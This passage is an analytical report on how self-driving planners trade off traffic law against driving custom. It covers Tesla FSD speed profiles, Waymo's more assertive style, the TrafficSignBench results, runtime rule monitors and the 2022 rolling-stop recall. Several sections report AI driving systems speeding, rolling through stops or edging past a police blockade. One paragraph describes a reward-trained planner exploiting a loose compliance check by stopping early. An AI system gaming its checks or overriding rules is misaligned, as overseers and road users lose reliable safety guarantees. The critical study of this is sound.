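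Here δ is the most by which the car may exceed the speed limit. With a limit of 65 mph and a δ of 10, the car drives at 72 mph when the traffic does, but stays at 75 when the traffic reaches 80. At a four-way stop, the parameter could be how long the car waits. After a full stop, the car might wait one second, roll forward half a metre if nobody else has moved, and continue if the others stay where they are. A shorter wait makes the car more assertive. Two cars with identical software that stop at the same time would both roll forward and then stop again, so engineers would have to vary the wait at random.

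RSS parameters can also reflect custom. Mobileye's *The Unwritten Rules of the Road, Codified in RSS™* (2023) suggests that one country might require larger distances, while another might prefer that automated cars fit in more smoothly with its traffic.

Engineers can also add a cost for inconvenience to others. Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, mention planners that reward courtesy and one that estimates other drivers' "social value orientation", which is how much weight a person gives to other people's interests. A common way to write this uses an angle φ:

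$$U=\cos\varphi\; r_{\text{self}}+\sin\varphi\; r_{\text{others}}$$

*U* is the value of an action, and the two *r* terms are what the car and the others gain from it. At φ = 0 only the car's own gain counts, and at 45 degrees both gains count equally. Suppose that letting someone merge delays the automated car by 2 seconds and saves the other driver 6. The car then gives way if φ is above about 18 degrees. But if the engineers also count a 2-second delay to each of three cars behind it, the others gain nothing overall and the car doesn't give way at any angle below 90 degrees.

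A learned planner can pick up customs, such as how far to edge forward at a junction, by imitating human drivers. It picks up illegal customs the same way, and customs differ between places. According to newmobility.news' *Flanders allows Tesla’s FSD Supervised on public roads (update)* (2026), Swedish and Finnish officials object that Tesla's training data come mostly from Californian conditions, which differ from those on narrow or snowy European roads.

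The fourth option is to let the user select a driving style. This makes the most sense in driver assistance, where the person who picks the style is also legally responsible for the driving.

### Learning who is expected to brake

RSS uses fixed rules to determine which car must respond to a danger. Cosner and colleagues instead estimate each car's share of the responsibility for avoiding a collision from recorded driving. Their neural network outputs a number γ (gamma) for each car, which is positive if the car has more than an even share and negative if it has less.

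The method starts with a safety score *h* for a pair of cars. The software assumes that both keep their speed and direction for one second, finds the smallest distance between them during that second, and subtracts a margin of 0.4 metres. A score of zero or more is safe. A control barrier function, a standard tool from control engineering, keeps the score from becoming negative by limiting how fast it may fall:

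$$\dot h\ge-\alpha h$$

Here $\dot h$ is the rate at which the score changes, and α is 0.5. The closer the score is to zero, the more slowly it is allowed to fall.

The rate of change is the sum of *d*, which is the change if neither car does anything, and the contributions $e_1$ and $e_2$ that the two cars make by braking, accelerating or steering. Cosner and colleagues split the requirement between them:

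$$e_i\ge-\tfrac12(d+\alpha h)+\gamma_i,\qquad \gamma_1+\gamma_2\ge0$$

If both cars meet their own condition, adding the two conditions together gives the original limit on $\dot h$, so the pair stays safe.

For example, suppose one car is 5.4 metres behind another and closing at 3 metres per second. After one second the gap would be 2.4 metres, so *h* is 2. With *d* = −3 and α*h* = 1, the two cars must together contribute 2. Here, each metre per second squared of braking by the rear car contributes 1, as does the same amount of acceleration by the front car.

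- With an even split, the rear car must brake at 1 metre per second squared and the front car must accelerate at 1, which no driver in front would expect to have to do.
- If γ is 1.5 for the rear car and −1.5 for the front car, the rear car must brake at 2.5, and the front car may even brake slightly, at up to 0.5.
- If the rear car has to allow for the front car braking at 8, it must brake at 10, which is about as hard as a car can brake on a dry road.

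The network estimates γ from a simplified overhead image of the scene and the cars' relative positions and movements. Cosner and colleagues trained it on drives in Boston's Seaport district from the public nuScenes dataset and assumed that the recorded drivers always did their share. So if a driver contributed 2.5 where an even share was 1, their γ can be at most 1.5.

This gives only an upper limit, because the driver may have braked for the car ahead or simply to look for a parking space. Cosner and colleagues favour the largest γ that fits the recordings, on the grounds that a recorded action is more probable if the driver had few alternatives. Training minimises:

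$$\lVert\gamma\rVert+\sum[\gamma_i-c_i]_+ +10\sum[-(\gamma_1+\gamma_2)]_+-0.01\sum\gamma_i$$

Here $c_i$ is what a driver contributed beyond an even share, and $[\;]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. The first term keeps the values of γ small. The second penalises a γ larger than the driver's actions support, and the third penalises pairs whose γ values sum to less than zero. The last term slightly favours larger values of γ.

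The learned values mostly agree with common sense. The car behind carries more responsibility than the car in front, and a car stopped at a four-way intersection carries a large share of the responsibility toward a car already crossing. These values don't determine which car should go first when both are stopped. The training data also excluded pairs of cars whose directions differed by more than 100 degrees, including cars facing each other across the intersection.

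To test the method, Cosner and colleagues simulated a car with a human-like controller and made it accelerate more than it should. A safety filter then changed the controller's commands as little as possible to meet the condition. They compared three versions of the filter in 120 10-second scenes.

| Assumption about the other driver | Recorded human driving that breaks the condition | Safety violations in simulation | Time off the road | Distance score |
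|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the worst possible thing | 44.0% | 0.83% | 1.48% | 290 |
| Takes an even share | 8.1% | 2.50% | 0.59% | 309 |
| Takes the learned share | 9.5% | 0.83% | 0.54% | 308 |

The worst-case filter would have ruled out almost half of what the recorded drivers did, which is good evidence that it doesn't match normal driving. The evidence that learned shares are safer than equal shares is much weaker, because if the percentages count scenes, 0.83% and 2.5% are only one scene and three scenes.

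The safety proof also holds only if the other driver does the expected share, and a share learned from behaviour may not be fair. If Boston drivers rarely made room for merging cars, the network would learn to place more of the burden on the merging car. In one simulated crash, a car turned onto a road in front of a second car, which kept accelerating. Cosner and colleagues concluded that the second driver was ultimately culpable, but called their analysis subjective. A court could well blame the first driver for pulling out.

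One proposal is to add explicit traffic rules to the method and compare responsibility between regions. Google, Waymo and Tesla have publicly described their own choices in simpler terms, as a speed allowance, a general driving style or a menu.

### Speeding with the traffic

In 2014, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, disclosed that its cars could exceed the speed limit by up to 10 mph. Dmitri Dolgov, its lead software engineer, called the allowance a safety feature (HuffPost UK, *Google's Self-Driving Cars 'Programmed To Break The Speed Limit'*), arguing that driving more slowly than surrounding traffic could be dangerous (Road Safety GB, *Google’s driverless cars designed to exceed speed limit*, 2014). The UK's Department for Transport replied that speed limits would still apply to driverless cars.

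Tesla makes speed a setting in Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and changes lanes on most roads while the driver watches. A 2021 test version introduced three driving styles, Chill, Average and Assertive. These changed following distance and acceleration, among other things, according to Not Tesla App's *Tesla introducing Autopilot driving styles with FSD profiles*. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, in an April 2025 version of Tesla's owner's manual, also describes a "Max Speed Offset", a percentage by which the car may exceed the detected speed limit. At an offset of 10%, a car could drive at up to 55 km/h in a 50 km/h zone.

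Version 14, which Tesla began to release in October 2025, added a slower style named Sloth, as Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14 comes with the laziest speed profile named ‘Sloth’* (2025) reports. The 2026 manual, Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, lists five profiles:

| Profile | Speed | Lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sloth (default) | Under the speed limit | Not specified |
| Chill | That of slower lanes | Minimal |
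| Standard | "Normal", adjusted to the flow of traffic | Not specified |
| Hurry | Faster | More frequent |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry | More frequent than in Hurry |

A later version changes Sloth to "at or below" the limit. The software also considers navigation data, posted limits, the speed of nearby vehicles and historical data from other Teslas. It can learn from the last two how fast people drive on that road, so they bring in driving custom directly. Only Sloth has a maximum speed that an outsider could check. Tesla made Sloth the default for new owners in January 2026, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026).

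Drivers of cars with the new profiles can no longer set a maximum speed, although Tesla's manual for older Model S cars still lists the offset. The scroll wheel that used to adjust the speed now selects a profile, according to *Tesla’s FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*. In August 2026, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, indicated that the setting would not return and called it an "anti-pattern", a programmer's term for a common solution that does more harm than good. *特斯拉确认不会恢复 FSD 用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports his comments and owners' complaints. Some owners find Standard too fast, while others have seen Mad Max drive below the limit. A software update can also change how a profile behaves.

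The driver still pays the fine when the software exceeds the speed limit. TechRadar's *'I wasn’t driving. I had Autopilot on'* describes a journalist who got a ticket after his car reached 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone in Standard mode. A driver who chooses "normal speed" from a menu has not clearly chosen to exceed the limit by 28 km/h, so Tesla's design makes the driver responsible for a speed that only the software controls in advance.

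European authorities disagree about whether FSD should be allowed to exceed posted speed limits. Sweden's transport agency was "quite surprised" that it could and objected, according to newmobility.news. The Flemish transport ministry, which approved the system in June 2026, answered later criticism by pointing out that the driver remains fully responsible.

That criticism came from Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists. It tested FSD for three days in July 2026, over about 400 km. *Full Self Driving dans les zones à basse vitesse* (2026) reports that the car exceeded the limit on 55% of the 30 km/h stretches tested in Brussels, and averaged 44 km/h on those. Citing the World Health Organization, the group adds that a pedestrian hit at 44 km/h is almost six times as likely to die as one hit at 30 km/h. The car also tried to overtake cyclists on streets where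 Belgian law forbids it, though it was generally courteous to pedestrians and cyclists.

Tesla did not respond to Reuters about the test, according to The Straits Times' *Tesla’s supervised self-driving system often misreads speed limits, Belgian safety group finds* (2026). In a study released that September, the company had claimed that cars using FSD match surrounding traffic and do not speed excessively. The Belgian test doesn't show whether the car was following custom. The car often recognised a 30 km/h sign and then displayed a limit of 50 km/h, so some of the speeding may have come from using the wrong limit.

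### Waymo's more assertive driving

Waymo's cars used to let the other driver go first whenever both reached a four-way stop at the same time. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes how this changed in San Francisco, where the cars became more likely to take their turn and passed other vehicles more closely. At a four-way stop with several lanes, one Waymo set off with the car beside it instead of waiting for its own turn. Human drivers do this too, and it barely delays the crossing traffic, which has to wait for the neighbouring car anyway.

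Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, confirmed that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He argued that passive cars disrupt traffic and that Waymo needed the change to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco. One rider had been stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. Waymo's cars now cross a double yellow line to pass a stopped delivery truck. Ludwick described this situation as a conflict between two traffic rules.

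Other behaviour in Bindley's article is harder to defend as custom. Police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car in September 2025 after it made a U-turn in front of a sign forbidding it, and another car changed lanes without signalling. A resident also passed on a friend's account of a rolling stop, but Waymo says its cars are designed to stop fully. electrive's *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025) lists several such incidents as confirmed by Waymo. But according to Bindley, Ludwick declined to comment on specific violations, so Waymo confirmed only the change in driving style.

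A car that is good at getting round obstacles also has to recognise when it should stay put. In November 2026, highway police near San Francisco were holding back traffic while they cleared debris from the road, and a Waymo car edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars. The officers had to block it with their vehicles, according to Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*. In Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, the reporter recalls that he had never heard of this manoeuvre when he first encountered it, but stayed behind the police because that seemed sensible. Neither article connects the incident with the 2025 change.

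### Should automated cars follow custom?

There is a strong case for having planners follow customs that fill gaps in the traffic code. When the law doesn't determine who goes next, a car that always waits is no more lawful than one that takes its turn, and other drivers find it harder to predict. Engineers still need to limit how assertive the car can be, because a car that edges forward relies on the other driver to notice and give way.

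Customs that break the law need a better justification. Dolgov's argument is plausible on a fast road. If traffic is moving at 75 mph and the automated car drives at 65, a driver 100 metres behind will catch up with it in about 22 seconds and must then brake or change lanes. The argument is much weaker in a 30 km/h zone, where the limit protects pedestrians and a slower car mainly delays the drivers behind it.

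Keeping to the speed limit is also easier to verify than matching the flow of traffic. An engineer can compare the car's speed with the posted limit, but the speed of "the flow of traffic" depends on which cars the software counts and over what distance. If many automated cars copied their neighbours' speed without a cap, they could reinforce speeding, since fewer cars would be driving at the limit. A manufacturer can also defend a car that kept to the limit much more easily than one it had programmed to speed.

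The best crash data predate Waymo's change. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same urban areas from 2021 to 2024. They read incident reports and counted only the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often per mile than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often.

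The second figure counts against the idea that cautious automated cars are bound to cause more rear-end collisions. But it doesn't cover motorways, where differences in speed matter most, and it can't show whether a more assertive style would have been better or worse. Tesla's evidence has a different weakness. *Article 39*, which the company published in support of EU approval, concedes that drivers choose when to switch FSD on, which can distort comparisons with manual driving.

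Ludwick gave no figures to support his claim that the new style improves traffic flow. The evidence on complaints is anecdotal and mixed. One San Francisco rider used to find Waymo's cars too hesitant downtown but now takes them there. A pedestrian was startled when one of the cars accelerated as soon as he had cleared its path. Waymo could test the claim by publishing rear-end collision rates and delays on the same streets before and after the change.

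## Making learned planners obey traffic rules

Learned planners are usually trained to imitate recorded drivers or to maximise reward in simulation. They stop at stop signs only if this training happens to produce that behaviour.

### Why learned planners break rules

Recorded drivers don't always obey the law. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles*, analysed drone recordings of four Chinese intersections and counted 545 of 12,994 vehicles (about 4%) as running a red light. Some of these may have been legal right turns, because Chinese law allows turning right on red if it doesn't hinder anyone, and the paper's printed formula has no exception for this.

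How much a planner copies drivers' violations depends on how developers measure its errors during training. Suppose ten recorded drivers approach a stop sign, and six stop completely while four roll through at 2 metres per second. If training minimises the squared difference between the planner's speed and theirs, the planner learns their average speed, 0.8 metres per second, and rolls through every time, even though most of the drivers stopped. If training minimises the absolute difference, the planner learns the median speed, which is zero, and stops. But if six drivers roll through and four stop, the median is 2 metres per second, and the planner rolls through at that speed.

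Rare signs have little influence on a planner trained on recorded driving. If 100 out of a million recorded moments involve a no-entry sign, the planner can get all 100 wrong and still be right 99.99% of the time. A planner trained with rewards for reaching its destination may learn to drive the wrong way down a one-way street, because that may be the quickest way to get the reward.

A planner's input may omit traffic signs. Many planners receive a simplified overhead view of lanes and road users instead of camera images. Smirnova and colleagues point out that simulators built from recorded drives often leave out most signs and road markings. If two scenes differ only in a no-entry sign that the input omits, the planner receives the same input for both, and training cannot teach it to behave differently in them.

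### Testing planners on traffic signs

Smirnova and colleagues built TrafficSignBench to measure how often planners obey signs. They took 34 signs from the Russian traffic code and wrote an automatic check for each. Most have equivalents elsewhere, from 84% of them in France to 100% in Turkey. Some signs share a test, such as the start and end of a speed limit, which leaves 29 types of scenario:

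- Six concern priority, for example at crosswalks and roundabouts.
- Four concern speed limits.
- Eight concern obstacles and closed or reserved lanes.
- Eleven concern the route, such as no-entry signs and forbidden turns.

Each type has 20 test maps, taken from real Moscow streets, and ten variants of each map, for a total of 5,800 test scenarios across all types. Another 23,200 scenarios on separate maps are for training.

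The scenarios are designed to provoke violations. In the route tests, the shortest route to the destination is forbidden, but a longer legal one exists. In the yielding tests, a convoy on the main road sets off just as the car arrives.

Smirnova and colleagues count a planner as successful only if the car reaches its destination without breaking the rule under test. They require both because a car that crashes halfway through a turn might or might not have completed it lawfully.

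One study tested 17 planners. Eight are standard planners, and only three of those are learned: PPO and CaRL, which were trained on rewards, and PlanT-2, which imitates expert driving. The other five are versions of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a hand-written formula for following the car ahead. Another eight, called "experts", are the same planners with added rule constraints, such as hard braking before a stop line. The last is a version of PlanT-2 trained further on lawful driving.

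| Planner | Arrived | Arrived and obeyed the sign | Share of arrivals that obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM, five versions | 51.0–66.4% | 7.2–9.0% | 11–17% |
| PPO | 67.9% | 3.2% | 5% |
| CaRL | 73.7% | 2.9% | 4% |
| PlanT-2 | 56.1% | 5.9% | 11% |
| PlanT-2 after further training | 74.8% | 72.3% | 97% |
| CaRL with rule constraints | 81.3% | 80.0% | 98% |

The last column divides the third by the second. It is approximate, because Smirnova and colleagues average the two slightly differently.

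The researchers call the standard planners' results a near-total failure on explicit rules. The combined measure also penalises cars that never arrive, but this explains only a small part of the result. CaRL arrived in 73.7% of tests but broke the rule on the way in about 71% of all tests, so it obeyed the sign in at most about 29%. By the same calculation, PlanT-2 obeyed it in at most about half.

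More importantly, the standard planners had no explicit access to the rules. A car that receives no information about a no-entry sign will nearly always take the shorter road, and the standard planners scored between 0% and 1.1% on the route tests. The results are therefore good evidence that ordinary training doesn't make up for missing sign information, but they don't show that learned planners ignore signs they receive. The hand-written IDM did only slightly better than the learned planners, so the problem isn't specific to learning. Because every scenario invites a violation, the failure rates don't apply to ordinary driving.

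The usual measures of driving quality do not reliably reveal these failures. Smirnova and colleagues ranked the standard planners and the retrained PlanT-2 first by how often they arrived, and then by how often they arrived and obeyed. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.23, where 1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse. Planners with fewer collisions did tend to obey more signs, but five of the nine are versions of IDM, so this may not hold for a more varied group.

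### Changing the input and the demonstrations

Smirnova and colleagues added the signs to PlanT-2's input before retraining it. Each sign appears as an object in the scene, as a car does. Another input stores the sign currently in force and any number on it, so a speed limit still applies after the car passes the sign. These changes made the network only 0.4% larger.

They then needed lawful driving for it to imitate, and generated it with the eight experts. Each expert drove every training scenario, and if it failed, it tried again with a different setup. The researchers kept only the runs that arrived without a violation and scored most of them by speed and comfort:

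$$Q=\frac{(1+\beta^2)\,v\,s}{\beta^2 v+s},\qquad \beta=0.25$$

Here *v* is a scaled measure of speed and *s* a scaled measure of comfort. Because β is small, speed counts for more than comfort. A run with *v* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.5 scores 0.86, while a run with *v* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.9 scores 0.51. The researchers kept up to two runs per scenario, 36,828 in total.

The researchers gave extra weight in training to the moments when a sign matters, and limited each sign family's share of a batch so that common signs did not crowd out rare ones. For signs that restrict direction, the input route followed the forbidden road, so the planner had to use the sign to find the lawful one. They also trained it on scenes from positions 1 metre to the side and 5 degrees off course, with the original trajectory as the correct answer, so that it would learn to recover from small errors.

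After retraining, PlanT-2 both arrived and obeyed the rule in 72.3% of tests, up from 5.9%. It obeyed the rule in 96.6% of the 5,800 tests and broke it in 198. It obeyed but did not arrive in 1,430 tests. A car that crashes before it reaches the sign may count as compliant, which could inflate the 96.6%, but about 97% of the cars that arrived had also obeyed. The experts obeyed in 94.3% to 98.4% of tests. Smirnova and colleagues don't report compliance alone for the standard planners.

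More than a third of the retrained planner's violations happened at crosswalks and roundabouts, where it obeyed the give-way rule in about 81% of cases. This may be because giving way depends on what other people do as well as on the sign.

To test whether the planner was using the signs, Smirnova and colleagues presented them as unlabelled objects in 580 tests. Compliance fell from 90.3% to 28.9%. Crosswalks were the only exception, because road markings and pedestrians also indicate where to stop. This is strong evidence that the planner relies on the sign information, but it doesn't separate the effect of the new input from that of the new demonstrations. To do that, the researchers would have to train another copy on the same lawful driving without the signs. The 90.3% is also further below the full test's 96.6% than chance would easily explain, so the two figures may not measure quite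 the same thing.

If a real car's cameras missed a stop sign, the effect would be much the same as when the researchers removed one. TrafficSignBench always supplies the correct sign, and most of its scenarios involve a single rule, so it doesn't test perception or conflicts between rules. Adding signs or the legal text to the planner's input isn't enough by itself, because the planner can still copy drivers who roll through stop signs.

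Lawful demonstrations depend on the experts that produce them, and a planner may still fail in situations the demonstrations don't cover. The retrained PlanT-2 shows how much such demonstrations can help, but a planner that breaks 3.4% of the rules in a test still needs other safeguards.

### Rewarding compliance

Developers can also penalise violations during training. In simulation, the car can run a stop sign thousands of times without hurting anyone, and developers can make rare signs appear as often as they like.

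The penalty for breaking a rule has to be in proportion to the other rewards. Suppose a planner earns 10 points for reaching the destination and loses 50 for running a stop sign. A half-trained planner that still runs the sign on one trip in four averages −2.5 points per trip, so it would score higher by staying parked. If the penalty is only 2 points, the planner still earns 8 points on a trip where it runs the sign, and it may keep doing so if it would lose more than 2 points from the delay of stopping.

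A planner can also exploit mistakes in the rule that checks it. If the check accepts a stop anywhere in the last 20 metres before the line, the car may stop 15 metres short, where the road ahead is clear, and then drive over the line without stopping again. The earlier stop-sign formulas had gaps like this, and a planner that trains on millions of attempts is more likely to find them than a human driver.

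### Ranking and rejecting trajectories

Developers can also leave the training unchanged and have other software rank the planner's proposed trajectories with a rulebook, or filter them with RSS or a selector like Autoware's. This software can only choose among the trajectories it receives. Suppose a planner proposes 20 trajectories at a stop sign, and each has an independent 5% chance of including a full stop. About 36% of the time, none of them would include one. Proposals from one network tend to resemble each other, so in practice that percentage would probably be higher. When none is lawful, a ranking selects the least unlawful proposal, while a filter rejects them all and needs another source of safe trajectories.

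Smirnova and colleagues add that filtering makes planning during driving more complex. They warn that filtering can fail in conditions unlike the training data, where violations are harder to detect and correct.

### Monitoring a car's compliance

Yu and colleagues designed their runtime monitor for government oversight as well as for warning the car's own software. The Chinese regulation they used has 49 articles on driving, 25 of which concern the behaviour of motor vehicles. They divided those 25 into 93 separate rules. The published monitor covers six representative provisions.

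For each provision, the software first checks a trigger to determine whether the rule applies. If it does, the software checks whether the car has complied. For the ban on driving along a lane line, the trigger is that part of the car is over the line, and the violation begins after six seconds. Yu and colleagues chose six seconds because 99% of the lane changes they recorded crossed the line within that time.

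The regulation also forbids lane changes that "impede" other vehicles, without defining the word. Yu and colleagues used two principles to choose a threshold. There should be no crash, and the other driver should not have to change their behaviour. They counted the driver behind as affected if that driver slowed by more than 0.7 metres per second squared or left the normal range of positions in the lane. From recorded motorway traffic, they derived this minimum distance to the car behind in the new lane:

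$$d_{\min}=13.6-3.4\,\Delta v$$

The distance is in metres and can't be less than 0 or more than 50. Δ*v* is the speed of the car changing lanes minus that of the car behind, in metres per second. The distance is 13.6 metres when the speeds are equal and 30.6 metres when the car behind is 5 metres per second faster.

A similar test could help define the gap, larger than the RSS distance, that a car needs before it pulls out from a stop sign.

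These thresholds misclassify many cases, even in the recordings used to choose them. The lane-change rule wrongly flagged 160 of 767 cases and missed 8. For left turns across oncoming traffic, Yu and colleagues required the two cars to reach the crossing point at least 3.4 seconds apart. That rule wrongly flagged 9 of 341 cases and missed 42. The many false alarms for lane changes fit poorly with their view that a monitor for government use should produce few.

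The monitor also flagged about 95% of the motorway vehicles it checked for breaking the speed rule. The rule sets a minimum speed, and Yu and colleagues attribute the violations to congestion. One vehicle was driving at 55.5 km/h where the minimum was 100 km/h. A planner that treated such a warning as a command would try to accelerate into a traffic jam. *No driver, No Regulation?* (2022), which describes what seems to be an earlier version of the monitor, proposes a module that cancels non-mandatory violations when the surrounding traffic justifies them. It lists turning the formulas into driving decisions as future work.

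Yu and colleagues installed the monitor in a self-driving truck and staged three violations on a test road. It detected all three, and its computation took about 1.3 milliseconds. In the lane-line test, it reported the violation after the truck had been on the line for six seconds. This delay is fine for a regulator, but a monitor that uses only past behaviour can't prevent the first violation.

The later monitor by Jian and colleagues has the same limitation. At the Chinese competition, it also recorded failures to give way to emergency vehicles and to oncoming traffic at intersections without traffic lights.

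### Repairing a trajectory before the car drives it

Runtime enforcement goes further by changing the car's behaviour. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) sits between the planner and the control software of Baidu's Apollo. It checks planned trajectories against Chinese traffic rules written in signal temporal logic and repairs any whose robustness falls below a threshold.

In one of their examples, the car starts 44 metres before a stop line. The plan puts it 8.15 metres before the line after six seconds and 0.75 metres beyond it after eight, when the light will be red. The rule applies within 2 metres of the line, so at six seconds the robustness is 8.15 − 2 = 6.15. With a threshold of 10, the repair works as follows:

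1. The software finds the earliest point at which the robustness is below 10, here at six seconds.
2. It calculates how strongly each variable affects the robustness at that point. The distance to the stop line has a gradient of 0.5, while the gradient for speed is almost zero.
3. It changes the variable with the largest gradient by the missing robustness divided by the gradient, which is (10 − 6.15)/0.5 = 7.7 metres.
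4. If a change makes the robustness worse, the software halves it until the robustness improves.

The software therefore moves the planned position back 7.7 metres, which raises the robustness to 13.85. This exceeds the target of 10 because the junction begins at the stop line, so moving the car back increases its distance from both.

This repair leaves the rest of the trajectory unchanged, including the point beyond the line, which the software has to correct in a later planning cycle. The planned speeds also stay the same, even though they no longer match the new position. Sun and colleagues accept this because they treat the planner as a black box. They would have to rebuild much of the planner to account for how position, speed and steering depend on each other.

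They ran Apollo 100 times at each of three simulated junctions where it was known to break traffic-light rules. The table shows how many runs obeyed the rules at three of the 13 thresholds they tried.

| Junction | Apollo alone | Threshold 0 | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined junction | 40 | 73 | 99 | 80 |
| Single-direction junction | 18 | 26 | 95 | 35 |
| T-junction | 45 | 41 | 50 | 43 |

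At a threshold of 0, the software often reacts too late. At 1.0, it also changes trajectories that were already lawful, and it altered about half of all plans at the T-junction, compared with 8% at 0.7. Because the researchers compared thresholds on the same junctions for which they report results, a threshold of 0.7 may not work as well elsewhere.

At the first two junctions, Apollo had mostly broken the rules by hesitating at a green light, and the repairs made it drive on. The average trip through the double-lined junction fell from 71 to 45 seconds. The large gains are therefore weaker evidence that the system can stop a car about to run a red light. At the T-junction, heavy traffic sometimes caused Apollo to issue a stop command, which takes priority over any trajectory, so the repairs had no effect in those cases.

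The check took less than 2.5 milliseconds on average and never more than 12, which is fast enough for a planner that has to react within 100 milliseconds. But Sun and colleagues assumed accurate sensor data and tested the system only in simulation, with Apollo's modular software rather than a planner that is one large neural network. In principle, the system could also repair a learned planner's output, since it needs only the trajectory and the predicted surroundings. It would not work with a network that outputs steering and braking commands directly, because there would be no trajectory to repair.

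A follow-up paper, *FixDrive* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), argues that runtime repairs should be a last resort, because users can't easily understand them and each one corrects only a single incident. FixDrive instead analyses the record of a violation after the drive. It finds the moment of the violation and the near miss just before it, and gives pictures and descriptions of both to GPT-4, which then writes a short rule for the planner. Such a rule might set the cruising speed to 30 km/h inside a junction when the light is green and an obstacle is within 20 metres.

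An engineer can read this rule and reject it, and the car applies it whenever the same conditions occur. Each repair took at most 15 minutes and cost about $0.08. Sun and colleagues report that the rules improved compliance and reduced collisions in their test scenarios. However, the rules change settings in Apollo's planner, such as its cruising speed. A learned planner may have no such settings, in which case its developers would have to turn the rule into new training data or an extra constraint.

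### How Waymo combines learning and rules

Waymo uses several of these methods together. Its driving model is a large neural network that the company can train as a whole, from sensor data to trajectory. But the network also outputs a structured description of objects, their properties and the road layout. Waymo uses this information to check trajectories while the car drives and to calculate rewards during training. A system that turned camera images directly into steering commands would give other software much less to check.

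Waymo also changes the demonstrations. A model called the Critic flags poor driving in recorded drives, and the company generates better alternatives as new training data. It tests the improved software in simulation, where the Critic checks it again, before release. Waymo used to rely heavily on recordings of human drivers, but its driverless cars have now covered far more miles than its manually driven ones. This should reduce the influence of human violations, but it could also reinforce the software's own recurring mistakes if the Critic fails to flag them.

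According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the Critic checks for traffic law violations and uncomfortable braking. Waymo also uses a vision-language model to interpret unusual scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand. This model is too slow to control the car in real time, so it only provides hints to the faster software.

The validation layer then checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. Unlike REDriver, which calculates robustness from fixed formulas, Waymo's layer is partly based on AI, which may help it handle vague provisions better but would make it harder for outsiders to verify. Waymo doesn't say which laws the layer covers, how often it rejects a trajectory or what the car does next, so outsiders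 can't judge its effect on compliance from the company's description.

The checks may also be less independent than they seem. Waymo argues that the driving software would risk "grading its own homework" without a strong Critic, but the Critic, the simulator and the driving software all come from the same underlying model. If that model misinterprets a hand-held stop sign, the car may drive past it and the Critic may not flag the error. Waymo also uses feedback from riders and local communities, which can reveal mistakes the model would miss.

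## The 2022 recall of Tesla's rolling stop

Tesla's engineers deliberately programmed its rolling stop, whereas a learned planner may roll through stop signs because the drivers in its training data did. From October 2020, FSD Beta, an early test version of Full Self-Driving, could roll through some stop signs at up to 5.6 mph (2.5 metres per second). In January 2022, after two meetings with NHTSA, Tesla decided to recall every car that had the software.

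### The seven conditions

The function worked only at all-way stops, which are junctions where every approach has a stop sign. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions, all of which had to hold at once:

| Condition | Type |
|---|---|
| 1. The driver has enabled the function in the FSD Beta profile settings | User's choice |
| 2. The car is approaching an all-way stop | Perception or map data |
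| 3. The car is travelling below 5.6 mph | Threshold on the car's own speed |
| 4. The software detects no relevant moving cars near the intersection | Perception |
| 5. It detects no relevant pedestrians or cyclists near the intersection | Perception |
| 6. Visibility is sufficient during the approach | Perception, with an unpublished threshold |
| 7. Every road entering the intersection has a speed limit of 30 mph or less | Threshold on map data or detected signs |

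If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. Tesla hasn't published the code, but the conditions amount to a guard, which is a test that must be true before a program carries out a particular action:

```
if (enabled and all_way_stop and speed_mph < 5.6
        and not moving_car_near
        and not pedestrian_or_cyclist_near
        and visibility_sufficient
        and highest_speed_limit_mph <= 30):
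    roll_through()
else:
    stop_completely()
```

Tesla's software treated the full stop as the default and the rolling stop as an exception. Traffic law has the same structure where it lets drivers cross a solid line to pass a stationary vehicle, but Tesla's engineers invented the rolling-stop exception themselves.

A car that approaches at 20 mph doesn't meet the third condition at first, but it slows down for the sign anyway. If the software checks the conditions repeatedly during the approach, the car will meet the third before it reaches the line. The third condition therefore limits the speed of a rolling stop but never forces a full stop by itself. The function allowed speeds as low as 0.1 mph, or about 0.04 metres per second. The stop-sign formula by Maierhofer and colleagues has a margin of 0.1 metres per second, so it would classify a car moving that slowly as stationary.

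The fourth and fifth conditions depend on what the software detects, so if the cameras miss a cyclist, the guard can evaluate to true and the car rolls through the stop. An error about the second condition is harmless if the car fails to recognise an all-way stop, because it then makes a full stop. But if it mistakes a two-way stop for an all-way stop, it may roll out in front of traffic that has no stop sign.

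The fourth condition also mentions only moving cars. A driver already waiting at another stop line might not have counted, even though that driver had arrived first and had priority. Tesla may have dealt with such cases elsewhere in its software, but its report didn't define "relevant" or "near".

The first condition required the driver's consent. According to Insurance Journal, drivers had to opt in to "Assertive" mode, one of the driving profiles that Tesla introduced in 2021. Tesla doesn't explain in its report how drivers enabled the function before those profiles existed.

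### From release to recall

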